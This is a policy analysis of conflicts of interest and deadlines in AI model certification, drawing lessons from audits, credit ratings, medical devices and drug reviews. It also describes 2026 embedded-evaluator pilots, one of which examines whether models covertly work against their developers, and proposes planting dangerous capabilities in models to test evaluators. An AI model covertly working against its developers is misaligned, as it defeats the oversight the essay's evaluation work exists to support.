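Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups also reported more truthfully in the treatment group, where the plant didn't choose or pay them and someone checked their work.

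The treatment plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average). Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The plants were already operating, so their position resembled permission by default. They only needed to avoid a bad report, and under the old system their auditors helped them do that. The experiment tested the four changes largely as a package, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk, because a second team can measure the gas in the same chimney, while no instrument measures the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon.

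### Credit ratings

Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. Many investors are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, so a good rating lets the issuer sell to them, much as a certificate would let an AI developer deploy a system in a less restricted tier.

In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings then rose to match them, mainly for bonds that would bring larger fees or had weaker credit. This is fairly strong evidence that who pays influences the rating, but it doesn't show which agency had been more accurate.

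The 2008 crisis is a better-known example but weaker evidence about payment. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest may have contributed, but so did models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. An agency paid by investors could have used the same models.

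Issuers may get lenient ratings without shopping around for them. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang studied securities built from pools of debt and found that triple-A securities rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The opposite would be expected if issuers had just picked the more generous agency. They think that agencies relaxed their judgements to match their competitors. A law that forbade AI developers to change evaluators would therefore still leave evaluators with a reason to be lenient if they hoped to win the next contract.

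### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

European law required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to obtain a certificate before selling its silicone breast implants. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its design documents and quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received these implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

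According to the European Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had its implants inspected. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to do either unless they had evidence that a product might not comply. The case shows how easily a company can deceive an evaluator that relies on documents and announced visits. It does not show that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a client, and a publicly funded certifier using the same methods might also have missed it.

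The Boeing 737 MAX also needed a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The *Final Committee Report* published by a US House of Representatives committee in 2020 cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of responding employees with authority delegated by the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

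The survey is good evidence of pressure on evaluators who work for the company they evaluate, but it doesn't measure how often the pressure changed a decision. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. Public evaluators could also have been misled, as FAA staff were when two Boeing pilots deceived them about MCAS, which the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. PIP and Boeing were both restricted by default, but that did not help the public once the certificates had been issued on incomplete or false information.

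### Certificates that reveal little

An honest certifier can still tell buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a market in which sellers know the quality of their products but buyers don't. A single certifier announces its fee and how much of its test results it will publish.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. A certifier tests the product of any seller that pays, and publishes only that the product has been tested. Buyers will pay $50 for a tested product, the average value, and nothing for an untested one, because a seller that avoids the test seems to be hiding something. The certifier can therefore charge almost $50, and every seller will pay. If it published each product's exact value instead, a seller would pay $50 only if its product was worth more than that. Half the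 sellers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of $25 for each seller in the market, about half what it earns by publishing only that products were tested.

In Lizzeri's model, when some products have negative value, the certifier checks only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Restriction by default would put an AI evaluator in a similar position to Lizzeri's certifier. The law would make an uncertified system worthless in the wider tier, so developers would pay for a certificate even if customers learned nothing from it. The law should therefore specify what a certificate must disclose. Lizzeri's model assumes that bad products hurt the people who buy them, but many victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be customers.

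Competition among evaluators may not solve the problem either. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. If developers choose their own evaluators, new evaluators may compete to satisfy developers rather than the public.

### What AI evaluators depend on

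Fees are often not the main source of pressure on AI evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free computing and access to non-public models. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to keep a cordial relationship with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

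Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a short deadline may not get to test the model.

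People also move between evaluation organizations and AI developers. There are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, and evaluators with the right expertise have often worked for a developer or might want to. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that evaluators may later accept jobs at companies they have assessed.

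Studies of rating analysts suggest that rules on job changes need some care. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts inflated their ratings of companies that later hired them, but not of other companies. But Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because they wanted to impress future employers in general. A waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have just assessed addresses the bias toward future employers without banning such moves.

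### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company and see its internal systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this with "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

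- Evaluators are independent and control their own reports. Developers do not own them, have no other significant business with them and do not tie payment to the findings.
- Developers embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are narrow and temporary.
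- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, after unflattering findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories run evaluation organizations and would benefit from these conditions. Still, the list covers most of the ways a developer could influence a result without paying for it.

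The companies began the negotiations with much less generous positions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

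Anthropic gave METR fairly strong terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly. Newer partners get weaker terms. In a three-level scheme Anthropic is developing, evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish.

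OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organizations. Their terms differ considerably from one another and from METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
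| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and employees | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After redactions |
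| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | After redactions; nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", without published details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The most important restriction for access tiers is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found a serious problem in a model that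 OpenAI had not yet released, it could tell the committee but not the public while the finding could still affect the decision to open a wider tier.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages either.

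OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to more employees. But three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. Whatever their reason, the firings may make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators.

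Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) takes the terms as evidence that the assessments are not truly independent. (Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.) That criticism seems too harsh for Transluce and Apollo, which can publish unfavourable conclusions and explain their limits. It fits Goodfire better, because Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic has a similar problem with Faculty, one of its evaluators, which is Accenture's AI business. Another part of Accenture helps sell Anthropic's products to companies, which appears to breach the Forum's first condition.

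One would expect the narrow scopes and redactions under permission by default, because a developer then loses little if an evaluator can't see enough. But genuine worries about trade secrets would produce similar terms, so the companies' motives can't be inferred from the contracts. The pilots are also very new. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027. None of the agreements requires a favourable finding before release.

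### Pooled fees and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate evaluators between companies. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be about $10 million to $50 million, by their 2025 estimate. Even the smallest contribution would probably pay for several audits at AAL-2, the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

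The Gujarat results support having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator. But METR and Transluce already work without fees from developers, and a fund would not get them more access or time. Companies could stop contributing if they disliked the fund's choices, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Rotating evaluators could soon exhaust the supply of qualified ones, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

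Randomly assigning evaluators would be most useful if AI systems were restricted by default, because a developer couldn't seek out a lenient evaluator or try another after a refusal. After 2008, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain complex securities. The SEC reported in 2012 but never adopted such a system, so the ratings market provides no comparable test. AI evaluators would have to be drawn from those with the right expertise, since a cybersecurity laboratory may be poor at judging biological risk. If only two or three were qualified, a developer could still seek favor with all of them.

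Assignment also needs an equivalent of the back-checks. An oversight body could occasionally send evaluators a model with an implanted dangerous capability, mixed in with ordinary cases, and pay a bonus for finding it. This would reveal careless or overly lenient evaluators. The check should also include models known to lack the capability, so that it doesn't reward evaluators who object to everything.

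### Conflict rules and licences

A licensing law could bar independent verification organizations from owning shares in the developer they evaluate, accepting success fees from it or doing other business with it. Other business was a problem at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and, in Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud. The law's restrictions would probably stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. But if the developer hired the evaluator, as the FRONTIER Act provides, the evaluator would still be under pressure from the evaluation contract itself. The 1970s ratings suggest that the basic fee alone can cause bias.

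The government could also revoke an evaluator's licence. As introduced, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general do this if an evaluator lost its independence from the AI industry, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The first ground directly addresses the conflict of interest. Under the second, an evaluator could lose its licence for wrongly clearing a model, even through bad luck, but not for wrongly refusing safe models, however many it refused. Basing the decision on back-checks would count both kinds of mistake.

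Revoking an evaluator's licence also harms others when there are few evaluators. If AI systems stay restricted until certified, closing one of three evaluators would leave its pending cases with no one to certify them, so regulators might hesitate to do it. Andersen's collapse after Enron shows that even a large auditor can lose its business, but that risk didn't prevent its failures at Enron. Nobody can count how many other auditors behaved better because they feared the same fate.

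### Liability

People harmed by a certified system could sue the evaluator, which gives it a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. But lawsuits can be slow. In the PIP case, French courts were still deciding in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light, whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. European lawmakers changed the certifier's duties more directly by requiring unannounced inspections of medical device manufacturers, since PIP had exploited advance notice of inspections.

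Evaluators may respond to liability by refusing to work. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act made credit rating agencies more liable for ratings printed in official offering documents, and the agencies refused to let issuers print them. SEC rules required those ratings for public sales of certain securities backed by loans, so that market stopped almost immediately. Within days, the SEC let issuers omit the ratings. If AI systems were restricted until certified and evaluators withdrew for the same reason, every new system would stay in the restricted tier.

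Most AI evaluators also couldn't pay for a large disaster. A nonprofit that earned $600,000 from an audit could go bankrupt long before it had compensated victims for $38 billion of harm. Liability for negligence, with compulsory insurance up to a fixed limit, would preserve some of the incentive to be careful without making evaluators responsible for failures they couldn't have foreseen. An insurer with enough past cases to recognize poor methods could also refuse to cover evaluators that use them.

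### Public evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need to please developers to pay its staff. It could also have a legal right to information that a private evaluator must negotiate for, although CAISI and the UK's AISI have so far depended mostly on developers' cooperation. Public money solves the payment problem better than conflict-of-interest rules do, but it leaves the pressure from blame and adds the political pressures that the Fable 5 suspension revealed.

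The House committee's report on the 737 MAX also describes FAA managers who overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. A public evaluator may depend on a company's expertise, or want to protect an important national industry. It could increase its capacity by giving private evaluators some of the work, but they would need the same back-checks. If the public body does those checks, somebody else should occasionally check its work, because its staff also have reasons to prefer one kind of mistake to the other.

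## Late findings, expiring certificates and changed models

Even an honest, well-paid evaluator can be late, so lawmakers have to decide in advance what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. Under deemed approval, the system moves to the wider tier. Under deemed refusal, the delay counts as a rejection, so the system stays in the restricted tier and the developer can appeal or apply again. Under partial permission, the developer can release the system to part of the wider tier, such as vetted customers, until the evaluator reports.

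Deemed approval rewards a developer for slowing the evaluator down, perhaps by sending incomplete files or submitting several models at once. Deemed refusal lets an official reject a system by deliberately delaying the decision. Partial permission gives both sides some reason to finish, because the developer still lacks most of what the tier allows and the evaluator has a system in use that it hasn't cleared.

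Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint, after which a developer may release a model that the government hasn't finished testing. Khan points out that this rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", and suggests giving the evaluator a time-limited extension instead. An extension would help with an occasional delay, but if the evaluator never has enough staff, it will also run out before testing is finished.

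Partial permission is worthwhile only if the first users bring a large benefit relative to their share of the risk. Suppose the recallable system in the earlier example had a possible loss of $300 billion. Opening the whole tier would bring $190 million of expected benefit a month and $300 million of expected harm, so waiting would be better. If vetted customers accounted for 30% of the benefit and 5% of the harm, opening the tier only to them would bring $57 million of expected benefit a month and $15 million of expected harm, which is better than either waiting or opening it fully. If benefit and harm both grew in proportion to the number of users, partial permission would never be the best choice.

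### What deadlines did to drug reviews

In 1992, the FDA accepted deadlines for its drug reviews, with a shorter deadline of six months for priority drugs. Missing a deadline neither approves nor rejects a drug, but missing too many could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in company fees.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many were later withdrawn or given a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. They first reported these safety problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many more. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and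 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably.

The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is much stronger. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate among those still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the peak in their approval rate moved with it.

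Carpenter and colleagues also looked at safety problems in 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were about 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They found similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble later. They suspect that the rush does the most harm to work at the end of a review, such as settling the warnings on the label.

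Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, re-examined the question with a corrected data set and more control variables, and found that the link to safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the objections wrong.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the disputed data. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. Haste before a deadline probably does make some reviews worse, though the size of the effect at the FDA is uncertain. This is compatible with Carpenter and Ting's finding that likely errors tended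 to fall as reviews became faster, because extra examiners could improve the average review while last-minute reviews got worse.

An AI evaluator could therefore make hasty mistakes even without deemed approval, if it lost money or reputation by missing deadlines. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes one remedy that Cohen, Gurun and Li propose, a "holding tank" in which regulators review some drugs from busy periods again before final approval. An AI evaluator could do the same with certificates it planned to issue in the last days before a deadline.

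### Compulsory certificates without enough certifiers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required notified bodies to recertify many devices under stricter rules. The notified bodies themselves first needed a new designation. Only 18 had one in 2020 and 36 in 2022, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, their association. In March 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) counted 21,376 old certificates still in force, about 17,100 of which were due to expire in 2024.

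Romania's medicines and devices regulator, ANMDMR (2023), told manufacturers that the EU had extended the deadline because of an imminent risk of device shortages and a resulting public health crisis. The UK government's *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period* explains that the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, got until the end of 2027. The European Commission (2023) had proposed dates in 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023) reports that the EU's health commissioner blamed the delay on the pandemic and shortages of raw materials, as well as the shortage of certifiers.

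The queue remained long after the extension. Chen (2026), in *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027*, cites a Commission survey that counted 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates by October 2025. The difference of about 15,600 overstates the queue, because some applications end in refusal. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of notified bodies took an average of 13 to 18 months to issue certificates covering both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time, so hiring more certifiers would directly shorten less than half of the process.

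Designating more certifiers didn't quickly provide equal capacity. Of the 41 in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission which found that more than half of device companies reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules. Some of those products may have mattered little, but the study shows that patients can lose access to a device even if no certifier rejects it.

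The EU could extend old certificates because the devices had already passed some kind of assessment and doctors had used them for years. A new AI model has no such record, so an extension for uncertified models would permit them by default. Khan similarly warns that if Congress displaced state AI laws before federal evaluators had working methods, neither set of rules would operate for a time. It would be safer to start a certification duty only after several evaluators had completed real evaluations on time.

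### How much work AI evaluators would have

Frontier AI has far fewer products than medicine. From February to early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least six models with some restriction on access: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4-Cyber, Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. That is about five a year for each company. At that rate, the roughly five frontier developers Khan counts would release about 25 models a year. The true number could easily be 15 or 40, since other developers may work at a different pace and the count leaves out unrestricted models.

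The table below combines this estimate with Brundage and colleagues' cost figures for their two lowest assurance levels. The second row assumes two further evaluations per model after significant changes.

| Estimated workload | Cost a year at AAL-1 | Cost a year at AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 new models | $7.5 million to $15 million | $25 million or more |
| 25 new models and 50 changes | $22.5 million to $45 million | $75 million or more |

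CAISI's budget of $15 million would barely cover the smallest of these workloads and leave little for its other duties. The roughly $100 million a year that Khan infers from a draft House bill might cover the largest.

Finding the people is probably harder. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six staff four months, or two years of work for one person. If every new model needed that much, 25 models would occupy about 50 full-time evaluators for a year, and 75 evaluations would occupy 150. These are estimates too, and Apollo's assessment covers only one kind of risk. Khan expects the main limits to be access to classified computers and expert pay, since AI companies want the same people. Ordinary computing power is comparatively cheap for evaluations.

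An evaluator that can finish 24 evaluations a year can almost keep up with 25 new models. If 40 arrive, it ends the year with 16 still to evaluate, which is eight months of work. If models were deemed approved after 30 days, most of those 16 would enter the wider tier unexamined. If they stayed restricted by default, the last would wait eight months, a large part of a frontier model's commercial life.

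Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself while there are few developers, and bring in private evaluators if the volume grows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for part of the cyber assessment under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would add a step and more time to the process.

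### What should end a certificate

A certificate can become wrong because the system changes or because people learn something new about it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate covering the model together with its data, the actions it can take, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. The certificate would have an expiry date, but regulators could suspend or revoke it earlier if a serious incident occurred, the evidence turned out to be inaccurate, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or they raised their own thresholds.

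Which events matter most depends on what the evaluator found in the first place.

| Event | Finding it can undermine | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed term ends | Any finding, since testers and attackers learn new methods | Renew; keep access open if the developer applied in time |
| New fine-tuning | That the model lacks a dangerous capability or refuses to use it | Repeat the affected tests |
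| New tools | That the model lacks a capability or behaves as intended | Evaluate the version with tools separately |
| Longer autonomous operation | That the model behaves as intended | Test it over the new length of time |
| Removed safeguards | That the safeguards hold | Close the tier unless the certificate rests on a lack of capability |
| An incident | Whichever finding the incident contradicts | Review it immediately; suspend access if serious harm could recur |

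The FRONTIER Act treats several of these changes as substantial modifications but requires only a new report from the developer. A certificate scheme would need someone other than the developer to decide whether a change matters. For small changes, the developer could notify the evaluator and proceed unless the evaluator objected within a few days.

Repairs should be treated differently from other changes to a system. If developers lost their certificates for installing a new classifier, they might leave a known vulnerability unfixed. Developers should be able to add protections immediately and have the evaluator check them afterwards.

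Renewing fixed-term certificates takes evaluators' time. Suppose developers release 25 models a year and keep each in use for two years. Besides the 25 first evaluations each year, a 12-month term would require one renewal per model, or 25 a year, and a six-month term would require three, or 75 a year. Short terms could therefore delay renewals until certificates lapse. Brundage and colleagues would reserve periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automated monitoring would track fast changes in a system's behavior.

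Saparning's last ground for revoking a certificate, a raised threshold, is the hardest to justify. Henry and Ottaviani's model of approval suggests that developers are less willing to test if the standard can change. Unless the danger is urgent, regulators should wait until a certificate comes up for renewal to apply a stricter threshold.

### A certified model that gains tools

Suppose an evaluator certifies a chatbot on 1 March for 12 months. The chatbot brings $200 million more benefit a month in the wider tier than in the restricted one. On 1 May the developer lets it browse the web and run code. These tools would add $50 million a month if safe, but they have an 8% chance of making the system unsafe. These figures for the tools are also invented. As in the earlier cost example, an unsafe system has a 2% monthly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a three-month evaluation catches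 80% of unsafe systems and passes 90% of safe ones. If the new version fails the evaluation, the developer removes the tools. The comparison runs to the end of February.

If the certificate remains valid, the tools stay in the wider tier for ten months without a new finding. Their expected benefit is 0.92 × $50 million × 10 = $460 million, and their expected harm is 0.08 × 0.02 × $100 billion × 10 = $1.6 billion. The expected net loss is $1.14 billion compared with never adding them.

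If the whole model returns to the restricted tier, users lose $600 million of benefit during the three-month evaluation. Over the remaining seven months, tools that pass produce about $290 million of benefit and $224 million of harm, because the evaluator misses some unsafe systems. The net loss is $534 million, less than half as much.

Leaving the old version in the wider tier while the evaluator tests the new one works better than either rule. It avoids the $600 million loss and produces a net gain of $66 million. A developer that understood the second rule would do this anyway, by testing the tools in the restricted tier before offering them widely. The large loss would mainly fall on a developer that wrongly thought its change didn't count, and on its users.

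The result also depends on how risky the change is. If the chance that the tools make the system unsafe is below about 4.5%, keeping the certificate in force is better than restricting the whole model. Below about 1.1%, it is also better than leaving the old version open and delaying the tools. So minor changes shouldn't need a new certificate, provided somebody can tell in advance which changes are minor.

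### Closing a tier that people depend on

Users build their work around a model once it is widely available. A hospital may use it to check software, and a company may build a product on it. If the tier closes overnight, as it did for users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, they can lose the service before they have a substitute, or switch in a hurry to a model that nobody has evaluated. Regulators know that closure hurts users, so they may hesitate to revoke a popular system's certificate. The EU's fear of device shortages had a similar effect on its deadline.

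How much notice users should get depends on why the certificate ended. In the earlier cost example, a system has about a 30% chance of being unsafe after an adverse finding. Keeping it in the wider tier for another month would then bring about $590 million of expected harm and $140 million of benefit. A month's notice makes sense only if a sudden closure would do more than $450 million of additional damage.

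If a certificate expires but nothing else has changed, the system has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. Another month of access would produce about $23 million of expected harm and $198 million of benefit, so closing the tier because the evaluator is late with a renewal would do more harm than good.

Under the EU's extension, manufacturers got more time only if they applied by 26 May 2024 and had a signed agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024, according to the British certifier BSI. An AI developer could similarly keep a tier open past its certificate's end date if it had applied for renewal on time and answered the evaluator's questions. It could also stop accepting new customers in the meantime, so that fewer people would be affected if the renewal failed.

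After an adverse finding, the least disruptive option is often to move users back to the last version whose certificate is still valid. The developer would have to keep that version running and tell customers how it differs. For systems that work autonomously for days, the developer would also need a way to stop unfinished tasks safely, since cutting off an agent halfway through updating a hospital's network could do damage.

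## Designs between full restriction and free release

Closing a deployment tier does less damage when it has only partly opened. Several proposals widen access in steps or attach conditions to it. They differ mainly in what the developer must submit and when access is reduced again.

### Assigning every system to a tier

Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers by purpose. The learning tier holds small, deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously and whose weights can be public. The exploration tier is for researchers and businesses, who may have to identify themselves to use its more capable models. The frontier tier is for vetted organizations. The operator logs their use and can cut it off.

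The developer declares the system's purpose and submits evidence of its safety. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body to assign the tier, because developers' own assignments lack verification and statutory thresholds are slow and coarse. The body rates the system's capability, its autonomy, how much harm is possible in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest rating decides:

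tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety).

A tutoring program that could control other computers for days would therefore move towards the frontier tier, however harmless its purpose.

If the developer hasn't shown that the system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or goes into the next stricter tier until the developer provides evidence of safety. This is a mild form of restriction by default. For example, an unproven classroom model might be open only to registered users. An unproven frontier model would get the narrowest frontier access, since there is no stricter tier.

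Assigning the tier by the strictest rating makes the scheme cautious. Suppose a system belongs in the exploration tier on all four ratings, and the evaluator rates each one too strictly 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system has a 34% chance of being placed in the frontier tier. But a system that belongs in the frontier tier on two ratings would be placed in a less strict tier only if the evaluator underrated both.

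Toh and Jain want evaluators to check whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, which they call the test that matters for any open-weight release. They also accept that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that the frontier tier concentrates capability among fewer organizations.

### A minimum on every dimension

Saparning would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The developer submits test results, logs, monitoring plans and other required evidence. If any of it is missing, the evaluator refuses permission or refers the case for human review.

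In high-risk uses, every score must reach a minimum that the regulator sets for that use and country. If all the minimums were 70, a system with scores of 95, 90, 90, 85 and 40 would fail, although its average is 80. This stops a developer from making up for a missing off switch with excellent test results elsewhere. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the minimum. A score of 75 with an interval from 65 to 85 would fail, but more testing might narrow the interval enough for the system to pass unchanged.

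The evaluator can also approve a system with conditions, such as a human veto or extra logging, and software then checks that those conditions are met. Access closes again if the certificate expires or the regulator revokes it.

Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but the scheme rewards high scores, so a regulator would have to reverse the scale. The scheme also protects evidence with digital fingerprints, which show whether anyone has altered a file but not whether a test report was false from the start.

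### Certificates for a level of autonomy

A certificate could also limit the autonomy of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At level four, the agent asks the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level five, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

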